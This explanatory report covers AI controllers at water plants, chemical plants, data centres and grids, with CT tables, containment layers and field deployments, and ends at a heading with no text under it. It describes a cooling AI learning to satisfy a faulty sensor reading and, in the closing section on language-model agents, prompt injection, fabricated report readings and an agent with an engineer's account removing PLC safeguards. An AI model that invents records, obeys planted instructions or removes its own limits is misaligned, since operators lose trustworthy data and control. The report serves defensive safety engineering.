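TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II technology, which also needs extra methods such as further testing or a monitor. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep neural networks probably belong to Class II or III.

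The chlorine model is at level C, even though it only saves chemical and would not normally be called a safety system. If it is also in Class III, the report has no acceptable route for it. The utility would then have to choose a simpler model or separate this one well enough to reach level D. Operating limits help with that, but level D would be hard to claim while the model's mistakes can still set off the interlock. The model also cannot keep learning in service at level C, because the report allows that only at level D.

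AI may be worth using nearer to safety functions in some cases. For example, a model might detect that an analyser is failing weeks before a fixed alarm would. TR 5469 puts AI of this kind at level C too, provided that it clearly adds protection and its failure would not make the remaining risk unacceptable. The plant can therefore use the extra warning as long as its safety calculation doesn't depend on it. The nuclear regulators also describe using AI to replace people who handle radioactive material through a glove box. The risk of the AI damaging the box may be negligible compared with the benefit of sparing workers the radiation dose.

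ISO/IEC is preparing the TS 22440 series as a successor to TR 5469. The first part will contain requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI describes the scope as unchanged, with some general material on how security threats can affect safety. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. CISA warns more broadly that current international AI standards are mostly aimed at office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. A utility can therefore get good advice on an AI safety function, but it can't yet show that the function meets a settled standard.

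### A chlorine setpoint that passes in autumn and fails in winter

The example plant's limits have to come from what chlorine does to microbes. Engineers' name for the plant's disinfection value, residual times effective contact time, is CT. Suppose the model finds that a residual of 0.6 mg/L is enough in October. With 40 minutes of contact, CT is

0.6 × 40 = 24 mg·min/L

The plant compares this with a required value for *Giardia*, a parasite whose cysts resist chlorine. US rules require treatment to remove or inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia*, which engineers call 3 logs because only 1 in 10³ survives. Conventional filtration normally earns credit for 2.5 logs, so disinfection must provide the other 0.5. A conversion table in LibreTexts' *How Much For How Long?* shows that 0.5 logs is about 68% inactivation.

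The required CT depends on temperature because chlorine works more slowly in cold water. The values below are EPA's for 0.5 logs at pH 7.5, as reproduced in the Maine Drinking Water Program's *Surface Water Treatment Rule Contact Time Tables*.

| Residual (mg/L) | CT at the example plant | Required at 10°C | Required at 5°C | Required at 0.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24 | 21, passes | 29, fails | 40, fails |
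| 0.8 | 32 | 22, passes | 29, passes | 41, fails |
| 1.0 | 40 | 22, passes | 30, passes | 42, fails |
| 1.2 | 48 | 23, passes | 31, passes | 43, passes |

The setpoint of 0.6 mg/L narrowly meets the requirement at 10°C but fails at 5°C. The operator's screen may still look normal, because the residual matches the setpoint set by the model. Even the normal setpoint of 1.0 mg/L fails narrowly when the water is close to freezing.

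The plant would have trouble well before the river reached 5°C. Illinois, whose rules reproduce the EPA tables, lets a utility interpolate between temperatures, and a utility that doesn't must use the value for the lower temperature (Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Percent Inactivation of G. Lamblia Cysts*). A level of 0.6 mg/L stops being enough at about 8°C with interpolation, or as soon as the water drops below 10°C without it.

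Disinfection doesn't collapse at the moment a setpoint fails. The US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, include a formula that converts the plant's CT into logs:

3 × CT achieved ÷ CT required for 3 logs

At 5°C and 0.6 mg/L, the 3-log requirement is 171, so the plant achieves 3 × 24 ÷ 171 = 0.42 logs. This means chlorine inactivates about 62% of the cysts instead of 68%. The shortfall is small on one day, but a model that saved chlorine this way would repeat it all winter, including on days when the filters were working badly.

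### From the CT table to operating limits

The smallest safe residual is the required CT divided by the effective contact time. The setpoint has to stay above that because the analyser isn't exact and the PID loop swings around its target. In this example, the plant adds 0.05 mg/L for each of these and rounds the result up to the next multiple of 0.05 mg/L.

| Condition | Required CT | Smallest safe residual (mg/L) | Lowest setpoint (mg/L) |
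|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C, pH 7.5 | 21 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 10°C, pH 8.0 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5°C, pH 7.5 | 29 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 5°C, pH 7.5, flow up by a quarter | 29.6 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| 0.5°C, pH 7.5 | 42.3 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

Higher pH makes chlorine less effective, and higher flow shortens the contact time, in this case from 40 minutes to 32. EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (1999) lists the residual, peak hourly flow, temperature and pH as the measurements used to calculate inactivation by chlorine. The PLC needs the same measurements to calculate the lowest setpoint, and it should do so independently of the model. If two thermometers disagree, the colder reading is the cautious choice.

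Utilities can't solve the problem by adding plenty of chlorine, because it reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products that carry long-term health risks. EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (2020) acknowledges that utilities may have difficulty meeting the rules on microbes and by-products at the same time. Suppose the example plant sets its upper limit at 1.2 mg/L for this reason. At 5°C, the model can choose a setpoint between 0.85 and 1.2 mg/L. At 0.5°C, only one setpoint is permitted, so the model has nothing to optimise. The utility could switch the model off during the weeks when the water is that cold, or widen the permitted range by lowering the pH or improving the contact tank.

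This calculation is still needed when a separate rule sets a minimum chlorine level for water entering the pipes. Ohio Administrative Code (2020) sets that minimum at 0.2 mg/L of free chlorine, with an allowance for short dips. At the example plant, 0.2 mg/L would give a CT of only 8, so a model constrained only by the minimum could meet it and still violate the *Giardia* rule.

The rate limit of 0.05 mg/L every 15 minutes is still useful, mainly when the limit on the value is wrong. Suppose the temperature reading sticks at 10°C while the water is at 5°C. The PLC would then allow 0.65 mg/L, when the smallest safe residual is 0.73 mg/L. If the model cuts the setpoint from 1.0 mg/L as fast as the rate limit allows, the first under-dosed water leaves the tank at minute 115, so staff have nearly two hours to notice the faulty reading. Increases can be much faster, because a late increase is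 usually the greater danger.

### The grid's version of the same limit

Power grids have a similar rule, called N-1. A grid with N elements has to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

For example, two identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, might connect a hydroelectric station to a city. They could carry 75 MW each, or 150 MW in total, and every reading would be normal. But if lightning disconnected one line, the other would have to carry all 150 MW and would overload. The N-1 limit is therefore 100 MW, half of what the lines can carry together. An optimiser rewarded for delivering cheap power would learn to send 150 MW, because neither line failed on almost any day in its data.

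Control centres check N-1 by simulating the loss of each important element in turn. They can apply the same test to an AI model's proposal before it takes effect, and reject any that would leave the grid one failure away from an overload. After a real failure, the grid may no longer satisfy N-1, and operators have to rearrange it, usually within minutes, before another failure occurs.

Electrical faults must be cleared faster than human operators can respond. When a tree touches a power line, a protective relay detects the short circuit and opens the circuit breakers in roughly a tenth of a second. People choose the relay's settings beforehand, and those settings can be wrong for the situation. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected an overloaded line because the line's high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. The disconnection helped spread a blackout that affected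 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

An AI controller also makes it harder to count elements. If one model controls 200 batteries, a single error could change the output of all of them at once. A grid that could survive the loss of any one battery might not survive a simultaneous change in all 200. The sensible approach is to count the model as an element and simulate the worst action it is permitted to take. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise the same concern about AI shared by several reactor sites, where one flaw could cause failures at all of them.

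### How to contain a controller that nobody fully trusts

The utility can try to improve the model, or it can build the plant so that a bad model does little harm. TR 5469 favours a robust arrangement over relying on better AI alone. Some AI controllers on real plants already use parts of one such arrangement, which would work as follows at the example plant.

1. The PLC checks the data going into the model. It rejects missing, frozen or impossible values, and compares duplicate sensors. If the data fail the check, the PLC ignores the model's proposal.
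2. The PLC calculates the permitted range from temperature, pH and flow. It rejects a setpoint outside that range and keeps the last good one, provided that this is still within the range.
3. The PLC limits how fast the setpoint may fall.
4. A monitor on separate hardware, with its own analyser, watches the water itself and ignores the model's forecasts.
5. If the monitor finds trouble, or the PLC rejects several proposals in a row, the plant switches to the ordinary PID loop with a conservative setpoint. The model stays disconnected until a person restores it.
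6. If the PID loop or its analyser has failed as well, the operator doses by hand in proportion to flow and tests the water at the outlet.

The interlock on the outlet valve stays outside this sequence, as the last barrier.

Checking each input separately can miss unfamiliar combinations of inputs. For example, a model might be trained on data from cold, clear water in winter and warm, muddy water in summer. When melting snow makes the river cold and muddy, each reading is within the range of the training data, but the combination is new. Software can look for unusual combinations, though TR 5469 warns that small disturbances can still cause large errors in deep networks.

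The monitor also has to act early, because of the 40-minute delay at the outlet. Suppose that water at 5°C needs 0.73 mg/L at the outlet, and that a storm can use up 0.20 mg/L between an early analyser and the outlet. The dose might fall by another 0.05 before the switch takes effect. The monitor would then have to switch when the early analyser read

0.73 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.98 mg/L

In clear weather, the water might lose only 0.05 mg/L on the way, but this rule would still prevent the model from using any setpoint below 0.93 mg/L. The plant would give up part of its saving every day to be ready for a storm. It could apply the strict rule only when the river is muddy, but it would then depend on the turbidity sensor.

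The fallback needs to be designed as carefully as the model. A PID loop that always returned to 1.0 mg/L would under-dose near-freezing water, so the conservative setpoint also has to change with the season. Switching to manual is risky too, because the person taking over may not know why the system is being cautious. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, not knowing that the road is icy. An operator who saw the plant using a lot of chlorine on a clear, cold day might similarly think the dose was too high and cut it. CISA recommends that owners update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it.

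### What the arrangement can't catch

A false sensor reading bypasses most of this protection, because the PLC checks the setpoint, which is still within limits. If the outlet analyser reads 0.3 mg/L too high, a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L gives a real residual of 0.7 mg/L. At 5°C, the CT (disinfectant concentration multiplied by contact time) is then 28 mg·min/L, just below the required 29.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model sends ten harmful setpoints a year. The PLC's limits stop nine of them, and the monitor stops nine in ten of the rest, so the interlock has to act once in ten years. If the interlock fails 1 time in 200, bad water gets through once in 2,000 years. Now suppose the monitor and the interlock use the same analyser as the PID loop, and that it reads dangerously high once in ten years. Bad water then gets through about once in ten years. Adding a second analyser would reduce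 that rate much more than improving the model, which would have almost no effect.

Limits can also be wrong from the start. A PLC enforcing a fixed range of 0.9 to 1.2 mg/L would allow a residual of 0.9, which gives a CT of 36, when near-freezing water needs more than 41. The assumed contact time might be wrong instead. If a damaged wall in the tank let water take a short cut and the effective time fell to 30 minutes, a residual of 0.85 mg/L would give a CT of only 25.5. Even accurate chlorine analysers would not show this problem, because they don't measure contact time.

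The limits also don't protect against hazards the engineers didn't consider when setting them. The CT values above are for *Giardia*. *Cryptosporidium*, another parasite, survives ordinary doses of chlorine, so the plant depends on its filters to remove it. Containing the chlorine model therefore doesn't protect against *Cryptosporidium* getting through a torn filter.

### Walkerton

The outbreak at Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,800 people, is strong evidence against relying only on operators with test kits, even at small utilities concerned about the cost of this equipment. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into one of the town's wells. Seven people died and about 2,300 became ill.

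The safeguard at the well depended on operators measuring the chlorine residual every day. Ontario's guidelines called for 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes of contact. The operators often added too little chlorine to meet that level, skipped the measurement and recorded made-up readings. The contamination used up the chlorine in the water, and no instrument at the well raised an alarm or stopped the pump.

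A public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor found in 2002 that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak. Such monitors could have sounded an alarm and shut off the pump automatically. The inquiry also concluded that measuring the chlorine residual every day, as required, would very likely have made the outbreak much smaller, but it did not claim that daily measurement would have prevented it. Even when the operator is honest, a daily test can leave most of a day's water unchecked.

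The finding supports using a simple safety function, but not AI in particular, because an analyser, a fixed limit and a relay would have been enough. Someone still has to maintain this equipment, and a utility whose staff invent readings may also fail to calibrate the analyser or may bypass a shut-off that trips too often. The inquiry also blamed the provincial environment ministry, because its approvals and inspections had not led to monitors being installed at a well known to be vulnerable.

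## AI controllers that act on real plants

At a few working plants, learned models move valves, run pumps and set chemical doses without a person approving each change. Most published results come from the plants' owners or their software suppliers. The accounts vary in how carefully the benefit was measured, and few state how often people had to step in.

### A distillation column in Japan

One of the longest runs of an AI controller is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR when the project began in 2020 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. The plant has to keep the column's liquid level steady, and it saves steam by heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers couldn't do both,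 so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI.

Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controller took over the two valves in stages. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and returned it to training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months it only recommended valve positions, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. It then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

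The first test of direct control ran continuously for 35 days in January and February 2022, so it covered only winter weather (Yokogawa, 2022). Chemical Processing reports that the test had to last at least 30 days and finish before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. ENEOS Materials reports that nobody took over manually and that all products met their specifications.

The controller resumed operation after the shutdown and ran for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In a joint announcement with ENEOS Materials, Yokogawa (2023) stated that the plant had formally adopted the AI and that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. The baseline is the steam that the plant previously used to hold the column's level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant is smaller. The figure also comes from a before-and-after comparison reported by two companies with an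 interest in a good result.

ENEOS Materials now says the controller has run for more than four years without a model-related problem, but it may not have used the same model throughout. The 2023 announcement says the same model remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two accounts conflict if they refer to the same shutdown. If there was a new version, the 35-day test was of the earlier one.

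Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm to a larger job. In October 2025, Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reported that several Yokogawa controllers were running the removal of acidic gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. These "agents" are reinforcement-learning controllers, not software built on a language model. The companies trained them on a simulator, then introduced them at the plant in three phases. Initial results showed that the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acidic gases, fell by 10 to 15%, and power use fell by about 5%. The companies also reported a significant decrease in manual intervention but gave no figure, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

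### From advice to direct control at Google

Google took a similar step from advice to control in cooling its data centres. From 2016 an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports an energy saving of around 40% in the cooling systems. In 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres.

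Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know if they could get similar savings without it. Reducing workload was therefore at least as important a reason for the move as confidence in the model.

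Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the energy use of many possible combinations of settings. The software discards combinations with low-confidence predictions and, from those that meet its safety constraints, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system then checks this choice against a second set of constraints before carrying it out. Operators can switch the cooling from AI control back to conventional rules at any time.

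When Google removed the approval step, it also narrowed the range of settings the AI could choose. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some of the possible saving. Under direct control, the saving rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months. The saving is measured against cooling efficiency before AI control, so the AI's effect can't be separated from the effect of other changes at the sites. The earlier 40% isn't a fair benchmark, because the sites and baselines may have differed.

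People often cite Google's system as a success for reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as one without a public primary source to confirm this. The published description fits a predictor with an optimiser on top, like the example plant's model.

### Two cooling plants on alternate days

A later trial made a much better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI controller for chillers, which cool the water for large air-conditioning systems. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested it on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours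 after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

The AI controller used 9% less energy than the conventional controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned the conventional controller before the trial, which made it harder to beat. These savings are smaller than Google's or Yokogawa's but more convincing, because both controllers faced roughly the same weather.

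The AI could change 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as a range of 40 to 52°F for the chilled water, and software could enforce these exactly. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which the AI could only forecast. It made each forecast with ten neural networks and treated disagreement among them as a reason for caution. For a reading that must stay above a minimum, the rule was

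average forecast − spread of the forecasts ≥ minimum

At 5°C, the smallest safe residual at the example plant is 0.73 mg/L. The rule would accept a setpoint with a forecast of 0.80 mg/L and a spread of 0.05, but reject one with the same forecast and a spread of 0.10. The rule fails if all ten networks were trained on the same unrepresentative data and produce the same wrong forecast. In the trial, the AI broke these 24 constraints about as often as the conventional controller did.

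The AI took control only after an operator at the site flipped a switch. It handed control back automatically if a reading exceeded a constraint by too much or if no permitted action was left. Google or Trane could also switch it off, and a person had to turn it on again.

Engineers did not let the learned model choose the order in which the chillers start, because that choice has effects that last for weeks. They also wrote fixed rules for how many chillers should run, since a chiller could start or stop only once every two hours and the model forecast just 15 minutes ahead. A 15-minute forecast would also be too short to be useful for the chlorine loop, which has a 40-minute delay.

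Old plant data were poor training material because the conventional controller had kept many settings almost constant, so the records contained little about what happens when they change. Early models predicted energy use well without using the settings at all. Luo and colleagues caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the forecast changed as engineers expected. The same problem could easily arise at the example plant, where a model trained on years of data at 1.0 mg/L could forecast the outlet residual accurately without having learned what a setpoint of 0.85 mg/L would do.

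They also let the AI experiment. About 5% of its choices, or roughly 14 a day, were promising actions whose results it couldn't predict with confidence. Letting a shop get slightly warm is acceptable if it produces better data, but a waterworks can't test low chlorine doses on the water it supplies to customers.

The AI also learned to work around faulty sensors. At times a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI had learned that setting the chiller to 47°F gave 45°F in the main pipe, so it used that setting. This saves energy if the main pipe's thermometer is accurate, but otherwise the AI learns to satisfy a false reading. The example plant's outlet analyser poses the same danger.

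The trials took place between the cool and warm seasons. Savings were smallest in hot weather with high demand, when a cooling failure would matter most. The 2026 survey still classes the trials as two field experiments rather than a long-term deployment.

### Chemical dosing at K-water's plants

The closest real counterpart to the example plant is in Hwaseong, South Korea, where the state-owned water company K-water runs an "AI water treatment plant". According to notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the plant has a capacity of 260,000 m³ a day and a staff of 25, and human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses is minimal.

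*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a set of company slides, describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from the intake valves to the ozone dose. The models make new predictions every one to five minutes, and the plant automatically adjusts valves, doses and equipment schedules. Most of the models use decision trees or comparisons with similar past cases rather than deep neural networks.

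To set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle, the software reads the raw water's turbidity, temperature, pH and electrical conductivity and sorts the water into one of ten types. It has separate models for normal water, heavy rain, high turbidity and excess algae. The chosen model predicts the dose, the plant applies it, and later readings are used to correct it. For chlorine, the software uses the residual chlorine at several points, the current dose and the temperature. It predicts how long the water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, then sets the dose.

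Faster responses could plausibly improve safety as well as lower costs. K-water estimates that an operator who sets the dose from a laboratory test and a reference table takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river. But sorting water into types is least reliable when the river fits none of them, such as when a storm arrives during an algal bloom.

K-water trained the models on one to three years of operating and experimental data. If a certain kind of flood has a one in ten chance of occurring in any year, the chance that three years of data include one is

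1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The flood model may therefore never have seen the flood that matters most.

The results are less clear than the design. K-water reports that the first stage, in 2019 and 2020, cut chemical use by 4%. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a page published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, lists cuts of 14% in chemical use and 10% in power use. It describes the certificate as independent validation of the plant's technological performance, but gives no baseline, period or method for the figures. It also lists a 117% carbon reduction without explaining how a reduction could exceed 100%.

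K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes the company's plan to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, and the 2025 slides present this as done. The slides give a total saving of $6.79 million a year.

| Source of the saving | Per year | Average per plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer equipment inspections | $3.15 million | $73,000 |
| Chemicals and disinfection | $1.94 million | $45,000 |
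| Electricity | $1.44 million | $33,000 |
| Accident prevention | $0.25 million | $6,000 |

Almost half the savings come from sensors and software that detect failing equipment, which don't require AI to control anything. Chemical savings average about $45,000 per plant, a modest return for letting a model set the doses, although K-water also expects steadier water quality. The project cost $34.6 million, about five years of savings. Blue Dot Network describes the savings across the 43 plants as projected, so they may not have been measured.

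Blue Dot Network also claims that the Hwaseong plant no longer relies on manual intervention in a crisis, such as muddy water after heavy rain. This is the most important claim about the plant and the hardest to judge, because neither K-water's slides nor Blue Dot Network's page includes data on how often operators overruled the AI, how many of its doses the plant's limits blocked, or how the system performed in individual storms.

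### Other water and wastewater projects

Asia Business Daily has reported on four other Korean projects at different stages. The city of Daejeon began full operation of automatic coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong plant in May 2025 (*Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). KICT, a government institute, has demonstrated a system that tries each dose in a virtual copy of the plant first (*Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*). Guri City tried AI at a sewage works (*Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings*). SK ecoplant ran its own trial, which the company described to the newspaper (*SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*).

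Much of the wastewater work concerns aeration, in which blowers push air into tanks for the microbes that break down waste. The best-known European example is Cuxhaven in Germany, where the utility EWE treats waste equivalent to that of up to 400,000 people. Xylem's *Cuxhaven Germany reduces aeration energy use* dates the project to early 2017 and describes a real-time decision support system, so Cuxhaven isn't clear evidence of closed-loop control. Xylem's *Wastewater treatment plant uses AI to reduce aeration energy use* reports a 30% saving, but this is a vendor's claim because Xylem sells the system.

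The research paper *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* reports an on-site evaluation of a model that chooses coagulant doses and mixing conditions. Another, *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026), presents a learned simulator that an operator can use to compare two aeration plans for the next 12 to 36 hours.

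| Project | Stage | What the AI does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolpyeong, Daejeon | Full scale | Doses coagulant | In full operation from May 2025 |
| Cuxhaven | Full scale, as decision support | Works out the air and chemicals needed | 30% less energy for aeration |
| SK ecoplant | In-house trial in 2024 at a works treating up to 70,000 m³ a day | Runs blowers and doses chemicals | 37.2% less blower energy |
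| Guri City | Trial operation | Manages sewage treatment | 14% less chemical and 28% less blown air than before installation |
| Coagulation model | On-site evaluation | Chooses dose and mixing conditions | 33.7% less coagulant and 81.4% less mixing energy |
| KICT | Demonstration, announced December 2025 | Seven models predict the coagulant dose every hour | Virtual plant checks each prediction first |
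| Aeration simulator | Simulation | Forecasts ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen | Supports an operator's choice and controls nothing |

SK ecoplant's 37.2% saving in blower electricity needs the most careful interpretation. The company explained that blowers run around the clock and that staff mostly leave them on a high setting because constant adjustment is difficult. A conventional feedback loop that measured the oxygen in the tanks would also have saved energy compared with that practice, so the figure shows the value of automatic control but not how much of the saving depends on AI. Blowers use 30 to 40% of a wastewater plant's electricity, so the saving is about 11 to 15% of the plant's total electricity use.

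The coagulation model solves the training problem that Luo and colleagues had in their cooling plants. Its developers put no customers at risk because they collected data from jar tests on many kinds of raw water. A utility could prepare a chlorine model in much the same way, by measuring how quickly different samples of river water use up different doses. Jar tests can't reproduce the flow through a full-sized tank, so the utility would still have to check the model on the plant.

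KICT's virtual plant adds little protection if it learned from the same records as the seven models.

Coagulant dosing is probably a safer place to start than chlorine dosing. A bad coagulant dose usually shows up as cloudy water in the settling basin, before the water reaches the filters and disinfection stage. At the example plant, chlorine is the last treatment before the water leaves. Coagulation still matters for safety, because filters remove *Cryptosporidium* poorly if the particles haven't clumped properly.

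### Power grids

Grid control rooms mostly use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Operators and conventional optimisation software use the forecasts to decide which power stations should run and how much reserve to keep. Other tools recommend ways to relieve an overloaded line, and an operator chooses one.

Research on AI that runs a transmission network by itself has relied mainly on simulation. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each entry controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can switch lines on or off, change how they connect inside substations and shift generation between power stations, and it fails if overloads spread into a blackout. The best entries kept the grid running in cases where doing nothing would have ended in a blackout.

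One round, in 2021, also tested whether the AI could warn an imaginary operator before it ran into problems. The organisers limited how often it could do so, because a real operator can't attend to constant warnings. This test is closer to what a control room needs than a score for running the grid alone. But a simulated grid has accurate readings and circuit breakers that open on command, and an AI that causes a simulated blackout can start again. The competitions are good evidence that software can find useful switching actions that people might miss, but much weaker evidence that it could be trusted to carry them out.

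### "It ran without incident"

A successful trial usually leads to a request to give the AI more authority. Suppose the example plant's model has set the chlorine residual for a year, within limits of 0.9 to 1.2 mg/L. It has sent 35,040 setpoints, and no under-dosed water has left the tank. Because of this record, the plant manager proposes lowering the bottom limit to 0.8 mg/L in warm weather and leaving the control room empty at night.

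The year is good evidence that the model can do the same job under the same limits. The four years at Yokkaichi are similar evidence for two valves on one column. But no setpoint below 0.9 mg/L ever reached the example plant's pump, so the year didn't directly test 0.8. The limit may also be what kept the water safe. That would be the case if the PLC rejected 200 setpoints below 0.9 during the year, and lowering the limit would then let some of those setpoints through. The manager should look at the rejected proposals before counting incidents.

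A second gap is the limited evidence on rare conditions. A condition with a one in ten chance of arising in any year has only a 34% chance of arising at least once in four years, so the Yokkaichi run, though long for this field, would probably have missed it. The cooling trials lasted three months per site, and the AI retrained itself every day, so no single version of the model ran for long.

Interventions are the least documented aspect of these controllers. ENEOS Materials reports no interventions in the 35-day test, but one of its staff recalled that operators phoned him several times during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The AI kept running and the product stayed within specification, so the operators' worries may have been unfounded. They may also have felt unable to stop the AI without permission, in which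 case the absence of interventions partly reflects who had the authority to intervene. Luo and colleagues mention that their AI sometimes lost control of the plant, which helped them find faulty data, but they don't report how often this happened.

Besides counting interventions, the example plant would need to record the weather, the raw readings, the model's proposal and the operator's reason for each one, because an operator can overrule a good setpoint as well as a bad one. An engineer could then work out what the residual would have been if the operator had accepted the model's proposal. Ten interventions spread evenly over the year might reflect only the operators' preferences, but ten during the same two storms would be a reason to keep the model off in storms.

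Google's 2018 change is a better model than the manager's proposal, because Google tightened the limits when it removed the approval step and planned to widen them later. The example plant could let the model run at night with the minimum raised to 0.95 mg/L, and try 0.85 mg/L only on warm days with an operator present. Making these changes separately would help staff identify which one to reverse if a problem occurred.

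## Language-model agents and access to control systems

The AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Hwaseong output numbers, such as a valve position or a chemical dose. An AI agent built on a language model starts from a goal written in ordinary language. It chooses a step, carries it out through a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next. If the manager of the example plant asks an agent to cut chlorine costs, the agent might search the historian, read the maintenance log, email a supplier for a price and recommend a lower setpoint.

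### How an agent differs from a dosing optimiser

The dosing model can only choose a setpoint, and the PLC accepts only values from 0.9 to 1.2 mg/L. In steps of 0.01 mg/L, that leaves 31 possible setpoints, and an engineer can work out what each would do to the water. An agent that chooses one of ten tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences of tool use, and what it writes in each query or email adds more variation, so nobody can test every possibility.

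An agent's inputs are also harder to check than the dosing model's. The dosing model reads temperature, pH and similar measurements, and the PLC can reject an impossible value such as a river at 80°C. An agent also reads shift notes, manuals and emails, which a simple range check can't validate. This exposes it to an attack called prompt injection, in which someone plants a command in material the agent will read, and the agent treats it as a request from its user. CISA lists prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI.

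An agent may also respond differently to the same situation, for example by recommending 0.95 mg/L on one run and 1.05 on the next. Engineers can turn down the randomness, but a differently worded shift note might still change the answer. This makes rare errors hard to find. If an agent makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 100 test runs reveal nothing is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

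At one recommendation every 15 minutes, the plant would then get a dangerous one about every ten days.

### Four grants of access

The harm an agent can do depends largely on which tools and accounts the utility gives it. The table compares four kinds of access an agent could have at the example plant.

| Access | Example of use | What can go wrong | What could still protect the water |
|---|---|---|---|
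| Read exported data | Summarise last month's chlorine readings | The summary contains invented readings or leaves out low ones | Staff compare it with the original records |
| Draft a work order | Request recalibration of an analyser | Staff adjust the wrong instrument | A technician tests the instrument first |
| Propose a setpoint | Recommend 0.9 mg/L for the afternoon | The operator accepts a setpoint that is too low | The operator's check, the PLC's limits, the interlock |
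| Write to the PLC | Change the setpoint directly | A bad setpoint takes effect before anyone sees it | The PLC's limits, the interlock |

CISA mostly places language models on the office network. An agent there can't move a valve, but it can still produce a false record. If the chlorine analyser was offline for two hours, a language model writing the monthly report might fill the gap with a plausible 1.0 mg/L, and the regulator would receive a reading that no instrument took. An agent can also leak network and logic diagrams, which CISA considers highly valuable to attackers, if it can both read them and send email.

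An agent that drafts work orders can affect the water even if it has no connection to the PLC. Suppose a technician notes that the early analyser reads 0.2 mg/L low, and the agent drafts an order to correct the outlet analyser instead. If another technician follows the order, the outlet analyser will then read 0.2 mg/L too high. The PID loop will hold the true residual at 0.8 mg/L while the screen shows 1.0, even though nobody has changed the setpoint. Testing the outlet analyser against a water sample before adjusting it would expose the mistake.

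When an agent proposes a setpoint, it can also write a fluent justification, which an operator may mistake for evidence. The operator still needs independent readings, time and authority to oversee the agent. One way to reduce the risk is to have a dosing model calculate the setpoint and ordinary software display it. The agent could then add context, such as a repair planned for the afternoon, without being able to misquote the setpoint.

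Write access can mean permission to change setpoints or permission to change the PLC's program. An agent whose account can change only the chlorine setpoint can do roughly as much harm as the dosing model, because the PLC's limits still apply. An agent with an engineer's account can change the program, including those limits, so it could remove the safeguards that made it acceptable to let the agent act.

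### The case for agents that write setpoints

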